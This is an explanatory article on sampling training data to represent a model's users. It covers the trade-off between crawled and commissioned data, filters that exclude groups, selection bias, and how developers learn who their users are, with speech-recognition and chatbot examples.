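# Sampling Training Data to Match a Model's Users, and What It Costs

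## What it means to sample data for a model's users

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and the choice of examples strongly affects whom it works for. A developer can use existing material, mostly text, images and recordings from the public web, or pay people who resemble the model's future users to supply new material. The second approach borrows from survey research, where pollsters choose a sample of respondents to represent a whole population. It costs much more per example, and whether it produces a better model depends on the users, the kind of model and when in training the new data are added.

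Suppose a developer is building a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, for a country where 90% of people speak language A and 10% speak language B. The developer wants it to work for everyone, so the target population, meaning the people the model is for, is the whole country. This population is described by each group's share of it and by what people need from the model. Here the groups are speakers of A and speakers of B, but the developer could also group people by age or region. Nearly all the audio on the country's websites is in A, so crawled data, which a program gathers automatically from the public web, will be nearly all in A too. Open data, meaning datasets that anyone may download and reuse, will not add much speech in B if it comes from the same websites.

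The allocation is the share of the dataset, or of the budget, that goes to each group. If a developer only crawls the web, the allocation depends on what the web contains. A developer who wants to set it deliberately might start with proportional sampling, which here means 90 hours of A for every 10 of B, but population shares aren't automatically the right choice. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of language models built for Japan. The team trained the models' tokeniser, which cuts text into the units the model reads, on a mix of about 68% English and computer code, 18% Japanese, 9% Chinese and 5% Korean. They chose this allocation without using population shares, by trying several mixes and keeping the one that compressed text best across the four languages taken together.

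To get more of B, the developer needs targeted collection, which means recruiting or commissioning data from chosen groups. Its unit cost is the full cost of one usable example, including recruitment, pay and checking. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025) describes one such effort, which recorded 612 hours of spontaneous speech in the field in Bambara, a West African language. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (automatic speech recognition; Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes another that spans far more languages. The team planned to commission ten hours of speech in each of 350 to 400 languages, one hour from each of ten native speakers. They collected 3,350 hours in 348 languages, and in some languages they could not find ten suitable speakers in time. How a developer should split a fixed budget between A and B depends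 on what an hour costs in each and how quickly errors fall as hours are added.

### The stages at which a developer chooses data

Developers train large models in stages and choose data separately for each. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns general patterns from raw, unlabelled material. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and a speech model such as Meta's learns to identify a hidden stretch of sound among decoys. Fine-tuning then uses examples of the task, such as recordings paired with transcripts or, for a chatbot, requests paired with good answers. Chatbot developers usually add preference data, which record which of several answers people prefer. People who make these judgements, or who label data of any kind, are called annotators. Developers keep evaluation data out of training and use them to test how well the model works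 and for whom.

Pretraining uses orders of magnitude more text than the final stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gathers the figures for two openly documented language models, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage, and 45 billion in everything afterwards, so pretraining used about 130 times as much text as the final stages. SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 37.5 billion in the final stages, a ratio of about 210.

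Forty-five billion tokens is still far more than anyone could pay people to write, so most of the text does not come from paid writers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually build fine-tuning sets for chatbots by running existing test questions through templates or having another model generate the examples. Sets that people write from scratch, such as Databricks' Dolly-15k, are the exception because they take so much labour. Preference data can come from very few people. Peking University used 28 in-house annotators for its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, while Meta recruited 15,000 participants in five countries for a later one. Either group is small enough for a developer to choose its members, which nobody can do for the people who wrote trillions of words.

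Speech follows the same pattern. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes pretraining on hundreds of millions of hours of audio from podcasts, broadcasts and similar sources. Keren and colleagues pretrained on 4.3 million hours of unlabelled speech, then fine-tuned on transcribed speech. They give a total of 120,710 transcribed hours, but the components they list add up to about 177,700. The 3,350 hours they commissioned make up two or three per cent of the transcribed speech, depending on which total is used. Those hours would equal less than 0.1 per cent of the pretraining audio, and pretraining began before all of them had arrived.

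In the example of the two-language country, if the developer wanted language B to make up 10% of 4.3 million hours of pretraining audio, it would need 430,000 hours of B, about 700 times what the Bambara team recorded. The same 10% share of a 500-hour fine-tuning set would be 50 hours.

Fifty hours of training speech can be enough to make a difference. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on increasing amounts of speech in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

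| Hours of Kinyarwanda in fine-tuning | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| about 1,400 | 7.1% |

The first 50 hours of training data removed 32 percentage points of error, while the last 1,200 removed fewer than three. The single hour lowered the letter error rate from 25.4% to 17.0%, though the word error rate rose slightly. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the same pattern, in which the first few labelled hours bring fast gains that then gradually level off.

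Fifty hours may not be enough in other cases, though. The Kinyarwanda training and test recordings were clean, with one speaker at a time and little background noise. When Akera and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, the average word error rate was 30.3%. Well over a third of the worst cases had poor reference transcripts. Later training also may not make up for poor pretraining. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, a study of models that generate speech, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) know of no evidence that later training can supply basic linguistic coherence if pretraining has failed to.

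Evaluation needs the least data, and a thousand recordings sufficed for the Kinyarwanda tests. But a sampling gap in evaluation data also does the most to hide the problem. If the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in A and 50% wrong in B, a test set of crawled audio, all in A, gives an error rate of 5%. Even a proportional test set gives only 9.5%, which sounds tolerable. The developer has to test B separately to discover the 50% error rate.

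### Who the users are and what they need

The groups so far have differed only in language, which blurs the distinction between users' demographics and their needs. Demographics include age, sex, region and mother tongue. Needs include what users ask for, which language they ask in, whether a disability affects how they speak or type, and what device they use. In the two-language country, someone who grew up with B may dictate work emails in A and family messages in B, or switch mid-sentence, so a census figure of 10% does not give the share of requests that will arrive in B. A person also sounds different on a cheap phone line than in a studio, so Akera and colleagues degraded 5% of their training recordings to telephone quality.

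A dataset can match who a model's users are without matching what they say. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) compared seven speech recognisers for Akan, which about 10 million people speak in Ghana and neighbouring countries. All seven were trained on Akan speakers, but on different kinds of speech. Some were trained on people describing pictures, one on Bible readings, and one on short phrases about financial services. On financial speech, the recogniser with financial training had a word error rate of about 10%. The others that the team could test on it had rates of 86% or more, and two went above 100%, which can happen when a recogniser adds long runs of words that nobody said. On picture descriptions, the financial recogniser had a word error rate above 90%, the worst of the seven.

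A bank that recruited a perfectly balanced sample of Akan speakers and asked them to describe pictures could therefore end up with a recogniser that is useless to its customers. Subject matter is probably not the whole explanation, because the collections also differ in dialect, recording conditions and size, and the comparison does not separate these effects. Matching the training data to the test data does not guarantee success either. On Common Voice, a set of short crowdsourced recordings, the recogniser trained on that collection got 82% of words wrong, while the one trained on a single man reading the Bible got 64% wrong. The study also found that none of the training sets prepared the recognisers for the mix of Akan and English that Ghanaians often speak. The recognisers tended to drop the English or spell it as if it were Akan.

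### What goes wrong for the people left out

Researchers usually sort the harms into three kinds. The most direct is worse service, called a quality-of-service harm, which *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines as a system underperforming for certain groups because of characteristics such as ethnicity or gender identity. The standard example is an older finding, cited in the review *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), that speech recognisers got about 35 words in 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. People who get worse service do extra work to make up for it, and some describe changing how they talk so that the machine will understand them.

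Representational harm concerns how a system portrays people. The same review gives the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mostly pictures of Black women. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of opportunities or resources. Ziems and colleagues report that language models used in hiring can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects.

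When the stakes are high, poor service can deny people opportunities. Speech recognition errors that are a nuisance in a dictation app may lose someone a job if the system is screening video applications. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes a welfare office that replaces its staff with automated agents trained only on the prestige variety of a language. The people who most need help may then be unable to get it because they speak only a colloquial variety.

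Matching the data to the users addresses the first kind of harm most directly. It does less for the second, because a sample can have every group in its correct proportion and still carry the prejudices of the society that produced it. For this reason, risk catalogues list the two problems separately. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's list of the risks of AI systems, has one entry for "data bias", meaning historical and societal prejudice in the data, and another for "unrepresentative data". The second entry covers data that do not sufficiently represent the underlying population or do not measure "the phenomenon of interest", so it includes failures to capture people's needs as well as failures to include the people themselves. The atlas also lists unrepresentative testing as a risk.

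### Why the cheapest data come from the wrong people

But the cheapest data come from people who are already well represented online. An active minority of users produces most of what is on the web, and Ziems and colleagues note that this minority leans towards educated people in rich Western democracies. The developer in the two-language country can download another hour of A at little cost. To get another hour of B, the developer has to find a speaker, pay for the recording, find someone who can write the language down (its spelling may not be settled) and check the result. Keren and colleagues say that institutions that care about scale have mostly left small languages alone, partly because the effort is large and the resulting datasets are small. A developer who buys as many hours as the budget allows will buy A, and the recogniser will continue to work poorly for the 10% who speak B.

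## Why crawled and open data are cheap, and whom they leave out

An extra page of crawled text costs a developer almost nothing because its author has already written it. The developer doesn't have to find the author, agree a fee or chase late work, and usually doesn't have to crawl the web either. Common Crawl, a nonprofit with a staff of about 18, has collected web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download its whole archive for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, each with more than two billion pages. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023. At least 64% of them had learned from some filtered form of this archive.

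The developer still pays to store the pages and to sort them by computer, but those costs hardly depend on who wrote the pages. Open data are cheap for much the same reason, since someone else has already paid to make them.

The drawback is that nobody chose the authors. Suppose a tailor in the two-language country writes about her shop in language B, mixing in some A for customers from the capital. Before a model can learn from her page, she has to be online, a crawler has to find the page, and it has to pass several automatic filters.

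### Who writes online, and in which language

Many people are missing from crawled data because they are rarely or never online. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts the number of people offline at 2.2 billion. Others have a connection but can barely afford to use it. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's budget in poorer countries. In low-income countries, fewer than 5% of people used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023.

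The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares each language's number of speakers with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, while some languages of poorer countries are scarce online despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) gives more detailed figures, with web address data from July 2025 and a 2022 estimate for YouTube.

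| Language | Share of people who speak it | Share of web addresses | Share of YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 45% | 21% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 15% | 5% (all Chinese) | not listed |
| Hindi | 7.6% | not listed | 7.6% |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 4.2% | 6.7% |

French, at 4.1% of web addresses, is the smallest language listed separately, and Hindi is grouped into the remainder. On YouTube, however, the shares of Hindi and Spanish almost exactly match their shares of speakers, so a developer who needs speech or video may start from a less skewed supply than one who needs text.

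English's share of the web doesn't seem to be shrinking. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts websites instead of addresses, puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, up from 49.2% a year earlier. About three-quarters of English speakers learned it as a second language, and some of them write online in English to reach more readers, which leaves less text in their first languages.

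mC4, a large multilingual corpus made from web crawls, has about 9,000 times as many tokens of English as of Javanese, a language spoken by tens of millions of people. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), who document the corpus in *mT5*, list 2,733 billion tokens of English and 0.3 billion of Javanese, the latter on 0.6 million pages. Ziems and colleagues report only 600,000 tokens of Javanese in their survey, which would make the ratio 4.5 million, but they seem to have mistaken the number of pages for the number of tokens. The corpus also has four times as many tokens of Latin as of Javanese, although some of the "Latin" may be mislabeled text in other languages.

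That corpus dates from 2020, but newer ones are similarly skewed towards English. One that many researchers use is FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) calculated that sampling eleven languages used in South-East Asia by their word counts in FineWeb2 would make the data 94.3% English. The study's million-sentence sample for training a tokeniser contained 236 sentences of Lao.

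*TokEval* (2026) took thirty languages other than English from the same corpus, and Russian alone supplied 32.9% of the bytes. (Byte counts slightly overstate Russian's share, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a basic Latin letter takes one.) In the team's training mix, Russian rose to 54.2% of the multilingual part. The team had weighted the languages by how much text each had but then drew whole documents, which unintentionally gave languages with long documents more than their weight. There was 266 times as much Russian as Tamil.

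### How a page gets into the crawl

No crawler visits the whole web. Common Crawl decides which addresses to fetch first partly by how closely links connect them to the core of the web. If few sites link to the tailor's page, the crawler will fetch it late or never. It also skips sites whose owners have asked not to be crawled. If she uses social media instead of a website, the platform controls access to her posts. The World Bank describes this control as an obstacle, particularly for developing countries.

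There is no direct count of the pages that the crawler misses, but the endings of web addresses roughly show where the pages it collects come from, since many countries have their own, such as .ke for Kenya. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The true African share must be higher, because 45% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere. The African and Asian shares have grown since 2013, when they were 0.2% and 0.9%.

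Some languages may make up a smaller share of crawled data than of the web. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that crawl shares probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Developers can ask speakers of these languages to suggest websites, but this is slow. In one such effort, 67 volunteers added about 4,700 addresses to the list where Common Crawl starts.

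### Language identification

Next, developers use a program to estimate each page's language. They sort the pages by language and usually discard those with low-confidence estimates. For mC4, Xue and colleagues dropped every page with a confidence below 70%, then every language with fewer than 10,000 pages left. The resulting corpus covered 101 languages. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, count more than 7,000 languages worldwide. Bambara, Akan and Kinyarwanda, for which other teams have recorded speech, are missing from mC4's list.

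A language can also be missing because the program has no label for it. The program Common Crawl has used since 2018 can identify 160 languages. If B is not among them, the program will either mislabel the tailor's page or leave it unlabeled.

Filters can also leave out people who write in English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. It used these descriptions to infer the creators' occupations, interests and countries, then ran ten common filters on another page from each site. CLD2, a widely used language identifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. It mistook some English pages for another language because they were full of local names. Other pages mixed languages, and CLD2 expected only one. Asian sites still got the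 lowest English scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and page length. The true gap may be larger, because the collection contained only pages that another identifier had already judged to be probably English.

These tools date from before 2024, and language identification has changed since. In February 2026, Common Crawl's *CommonLID* introduced a test set for current language identifiers, built with language communities from web text in 109 languages.

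### Quality filters

Much of the web is spam, menus and repeated boilerplate, so developers filter it using some definition of "quality". For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. The more a page resembled those sources, the more likely it was to be kept. Men and people from cities are over-represented among Wikipedia's editors. As of 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

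Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and tried it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They compared the average scores of 968 schools with census data. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. Each effect was modest. Scores were one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher.

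The effects add up. The study estimates that one school would score about 12 points higher than another if its county were fully urban instead of fully rural, and its area had 54% graduates instead of 20% and homes worth eight times as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The filter's scores are weak evidence of good writing, so they can't easily be defended on the grounds that schools with more money produce more of it. The filter scored news from unreliable outlets as highly as news from reliable ones. On essays from an English-language exam, the topic affected the score far more than the examiners' grade did. An essay about advertising scored 67 points above one on the comparison topic, while a high grade instead of a middling one added about three points.

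Topic also mattered most in the wider test by Lucy and colleagues, who scored pages with a copy of the GPT-3 filter. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, and keeping only the top 10% kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. The tailor's pages would be especially likely to fail the hand-written rules that DeepMind devised for its model Gopher, which check such things as length, repetition and common English words. Pages that list products and rely on pictures tend to fail these rules, which removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law.

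The same study found little sign that filters simply favour the powerful. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored only slightly lower, and national income made no significant difference. Filters also kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, which surprised the researchers.

The particular filters in both studies are now dated. *TokEval*'s training mix, for example, takes its English from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that keeps pages a newer classifier rates as educational. A tailor's shop page would probably also score poorly with that classifier, but neither study measured this.

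### Toxicity filters

Many developers also remove offensive text, and the simplest way is to delete any page that contains a word from a list. Google used this method in 2019 to build C4, an English corpus, and Xue and colleagues kept it for mC4. The method deletes pages that contain insults, but also pages that discuss insults and pages where a community uses a listed word without offence.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on C4, using automatic estimates of each page's dialect. The word list removed about 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6% of those in white American English. The gap is much larger than any in the newspaper study.

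Image datasets have a similar problem. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hong and colleagues that a common filter for captioned images drops data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

Lucy's team tested each filter alone, but developers apply several in a row, and the losses can compound. Suppose five filters each keep 80% of the text they receive from group A and 60% of the text from group B. If B's text is 10% of the total at the start and A's is the rest, B's share falls to 2.6% by the end.

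### Volunteers are not a cross-section either

Open data that people make on purpose can be just as lopsided. In 2023 the OpenAssistant project released a free dataset for training chatbots, with about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, written and rated by more than 13,500 volunteers. Of the project's annotators, 89.1% were male, and their median age was 26. The project didn't turn away women or older people, but unpaid work of this sort attracts people who hear about it, have the time and already like chatbots, and those people resemble Reddit's users. Developers who want the judgements of other people generally have to recruit them.

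### Why more data doesn't cure the skew

It is tempting to think that a large enough dataset will include everyone. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), showed why this fails for a simple task, estimating a population's average from a sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the population average. In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between being in the sample and the answer a person gives. If vaccinated people are more likely to fill in a survey about vaccines, ρ is above zero.

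The formula is exact because the gap between the sample's average and the population's equals the covariance between inclusion and answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of inclusion (1 for people in the sample, 0 for everyone else) is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle term.

Random sampling works because it makes ρ tiny. In a random sample from a population of N people, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size, or about 0.00006 for the roughly 255 million adults in the United States. When people select themselves, ρ can be much larger, and collecting more answers in the same way does not reduce it.

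*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three surveys that asked American adults whether they had had a Covid vaccine. One recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week, but in May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points compared with the official count. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses a week, but it recruited its panel more carefully and gave reliable estimates.

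Under the formula, very little selection can produce this error. With 250,000 responses, f is about one in a thousand, so the middle term is about 32. For a yes-or-no question on which people are roughly evenly split, σ is about 0.5. A ρ of only about 0.01, far too small to notice in the data, is then enough to produce an error of 17 points.

A skewed sample's effective sample size is the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of about nine people would typically also be off by 17 points, so the 250,000 responses had an effective sample size of about nine for this question. If ρ stayed the same, the survey would have needed about 26 million responses to match a random sample of 1,000. The large surveys also reported very narrow margins of error, because the usual calculation is based on sample size and doesn't include selection bias.

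Meng's formula is about population averages, so it applies to training a model only by analogy. A speech recogniser can detect from the audio whether someone is speaking A or B, so with enough hours of B it can learn B well, even if A makes up 99% of the data. The analogy is closer when the input doesn't reveal the group. If older and younger users type the same question but want different answers, a model trained mostly on data from younger users will give the answer they prefer, and ten times as much data from the same people won't change that.

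The formula applies directly to evaluation because an error rate is an average. A bigger test set that leaves out the same people will give a more precise estimate of the wrong error rate.

### What cheap data do well

Crawled data are still good value, because they are broader than any commissioned dataset could be. Lucy and colleagues found 780 occupations and other social roles that each appeared at least 1,000 times, including quilters, hypnotherapists and notaries public. A developer recruiting these people would probably never have thought of most of them. Pretraining also takes trillions of tokens, so a developer who didn't use crawled text at that stage would usually have to settle for a much smaller model.

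Crawled data can also let skills carry over from one group to another. Xue and colleagues first trained their model on crawled text in 101 languages, with Swahili making up about 0.5% of the text. They then used only English examples to teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The largest version of the model got 91.6% right in English and 80.3% in Swahili, while the smallest got 79.6% and 59.7%.

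The team also measured how much targeted examples improved scores. On a test of answering questions in nine languages, the smallest model scored 35 out of 100 after training on English examples alone and 73 with human-made examples in all nine. The largest model scored 81 and 88.5. These results are from 2020 and cover a single test, but they suggest that examples from each group still help a bigger model, though by less.

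E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was to learn language from text scraped off the internet (*Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages*, 2026). The Gates Foundation, which is bringing together 60 organisations to improve language data, gives an example of what can go wrong. A pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model translates this as having "thrown away water".

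Transfer from English may not fix a mistake like that, because the model needs examples of how people in Malawi talk. Transfer also requires some text in the target language. Swahili had about a billion tokens in mC4, but Bambara had no section, so a model trained on that corpus would have had far less Bambara text to learn from.

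## Deciding who the users are and what they need

Before paying for data that the web lacks, a developer has to decide who it should come from. "The users" can mean the people who use the product now, the people the developer hopes will use it, or everyone who could. The term also leaves out people who are affected by the product but don't use it, such as the patients in Ziems and colleagues' example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes.

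Suppose the speech recogniser from the two-language country is built into a tool like this, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The numbers below are invented, and the last column uses proportional sampling.

| Target | Who they are | Share who speak B | Hours of B in a 1,000-hour dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 400 doctors at city hospitals that have bought the tool | 1% | 10 |
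| Intended users | 2,000 doctors at the public clinics the developer wants to sell to next | 6% | 60 |
| Everyone eligible | All 10,000 licensed doctors | 4% | 40 |
| People affected | Patients at the public clinics | 20% | 200 |

Matching the patients takes twenty times as much B as matching the current users. The recogniser has to work on patients' speech even if they aren't counted as users, so they belong in the target population for speech. But one product can need a different target population for each kind of data, and the developer should ask doctors how the notes ought to be laid out.

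Patients' families, insurers and hospital managers, among others, are also affected. Ziems and colleagues know of no formula for deciding whom to include. They suggest thinking about who is most likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design.

### What "representative" can mean

After choosing a target population, developers still have to decide what a representative sample of it would look like. In papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of the phrase "representative sample." *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies them to AI. Some writers who call a sample representative are merely asserting that it's good. Others mean that nothing skewed the selection, that the examples are typical, or that a description of the sampling method will follow.

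The other two uses matter most for allocation. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group at its true share, which is the aim of proportional sampling. Or it can provide coverage, meaning every relevant group appears, but not necessarily at its true share. If 0.1% of the country spoke a third language, C, a 1,000-hour miniature would include one hour of it, while a developer who wanted coverage might insist on 20 hours.

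Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 appealed to coverage and 25 to the idea of a miniature of the population (a paper could do both). Twelve simply asserted that their data were representative.

Some developers want equal numbers from each group, which is coverage taken to its limit. One measure of coverage in the review is entropy:

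C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

Here sᵢ is group i's share of the sample. With logarithms to base 2, a 90/10 split between A and B scores 0.47 and an even split scores 1, the maximum for two groups. The measure covers only the groups someone has listed, so a dataset can score 1 and contain nothing from C.

The choice matters for test sets too. The recogniser that did badly in B had an error rate of 9.5% on a proportional test set, but its rate would be 27.5% on one with equal amounts of A and B. The first figure is an average across the country, while the second weights the two languages equally.

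Equal performance is a different kind of goal because it describes the trained model, not the sample. Equal numbers in the sample don't guarantee it. For example, Whisper did much worse in Kikuyu than in Kinyarwanda after a similar amount of training.

A developer can also equalise performance by making the model worse for everyone. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested several ways of narrowing gaps between groups, using predictions from American census survey data. One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group so that their error rates match, reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. A developer who aims for equal performance therefore also needs to set a minimum standard.

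### How developers learn about their users

Census tables show how many people of each age or language live in a place, but not which of them will use a product. Researchers can find this out with surveys, which can also reach people who don't use it, but surveys are slow and often cover few countries. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) used web traffic instead. They divided the estimated number of visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by the population of each country in the Global Partnership on AI. Average use rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later, and in Singapore it reached 63%. The estimates rely on one company's traffic data and miss chatbots built into other software.

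Traffic data contain little information about what people ask for. Usage logs record people's requests, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of these logs. Public collections of chats lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's logs, collected the data for them and gave them aggregate results.

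The most detailed public usage figures come from OpenAI. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all the usage files in OpenAI's October 2026 release. The files draw on a million consumer messages a month, which a language model sorts by topic.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical advice | 26.1% | 28.1% |
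| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A developer who set an allocation to match these messages in July 2024 and never updated it would now have about three times the right amount of technical help and a third of the right amount of data from older people. Some of the fall in technical help may be an artefact, because the sample excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and so no longer counts programmers who moved to those products. It also excludes under-18s, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

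Global averages can hide opposite patterns. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where users with feminine names send the largest majorities of messages. Use in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali is heavily masculine. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

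Claude's users are different again. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. India still had the second-largest share of total use because it has so many people. To make a sample of Claude conversations match the world's working-age population, a developer would have to count each conversation from Nigeria 23 times as heavily as each one from Singapore.

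Anthropic's January 2026 report found that use was still uneven between countries, although American states were converging. It also found that the most common tasks mostly involved coding. Even allowing for the missing Codex data, a developer can't assume that one chatbot's logs describe what another's users need.

### How good the inferred traits are

OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so it estimates gender from first names. According to its notes on the first Signals release, OpenAI counts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender, and excludes other names from the analysis. It also leaves a country out of its comparison if at least half of active users' names there can't be classified.

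The 95% rule is based on everyone with a given name, so the percentage can be lower among those who use ChatGPT. Suppose 95 of every 100 people with a name are women. If men are four times as likely as women to use ChatGPT, the name's users will include 20 men for every 95 women, and only 83% of them will be women. Quartz reported that about 80% of ChatGPT's first users had typically masculine names, so the method was probably least accurate for feminine names in the early years. The problem shrinks as men and women come to use ChatGPT equally.

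Unclassified names could matter more. If a third of messages came from people with such names, and women sent 40% of those, women's share of all messages would be about 48% instead of 51.8%, which is no longer a majority.

Users report their own ages, and OpenAI leaves out anyone who hasn't given one. It also publishes shares of messages rather than shares of users, which gives heavy users more weight. If people aged 18 to 24 each sent twice as many messages as everyone else, their 30.6% of messages would come from 18% of users. A developer has to decide whether to match users or messages. Matching messages suits a model that should do well on the average request, but it gives less weight to people who tried the product a few times and found it useless.

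### People who leave

The biggest problem with using logs is that they underrepresent the people who most need better data. When a model serves a group badly, its members tend to stop using it, so training on a sample of current users preserves the gap in quality.

A simple model shows how far this can go. Each month, the number of users from a group is the number who stayed plus the number who joined:

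users next month = r × users this month + newcomers

If the same number of people try a product each month and a fraction r of its users stay from one month to the next, the number of users settles at newcomers ÷ (1 − r). Suppose 900 speakers of A and 100 speakers of B try a speech recogniser each month, matching their shares of the population. It works well in A, so 90% of A speakers stay each month, but only half of B speakers do. There will eventually be 9,000 users who speak A and 200 who speak B, so B speakers will be only 2.2% of users despite being 10% of the population. If 90% of B speakers stayed too, there would be 1,000 of them, and they would make up 10% of users.

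Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied a model of this kind in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They showed that repeatedly training for the lowest average error can widen the gap over time, even if the model starts out fair. They instead minimised the worst error over all populations close to the observed one, which protects small groups without anyone having to identify them. In a test of text autocompletion, this made minority users more satisfied. But no training method can recover the speech of people who are missing from the data altogether.

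Real usage figures are harder to interpret because people also learn. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that people who had used Claude for longer had more successful conversations. They may have become better at asking, or people with unsuccessful conversations may have left. OpenAI found that people who sent at least one message in their first 28 days were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

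Some badly served users switch languages instead of leaving. OpenAI assigns each user the language in which they write most often, so a B speaker who has given up on B and writes in A counts as a speaker of A. Demand for B then appears low in the logs.

Asking current users what they want can miss people who tried the model and gave up. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews in 70 languages with people in 159 countries, but they were all Claude users. Someone in Nigeria who tried Claude in Hausa and stopped using it would probably not have received an invitation.

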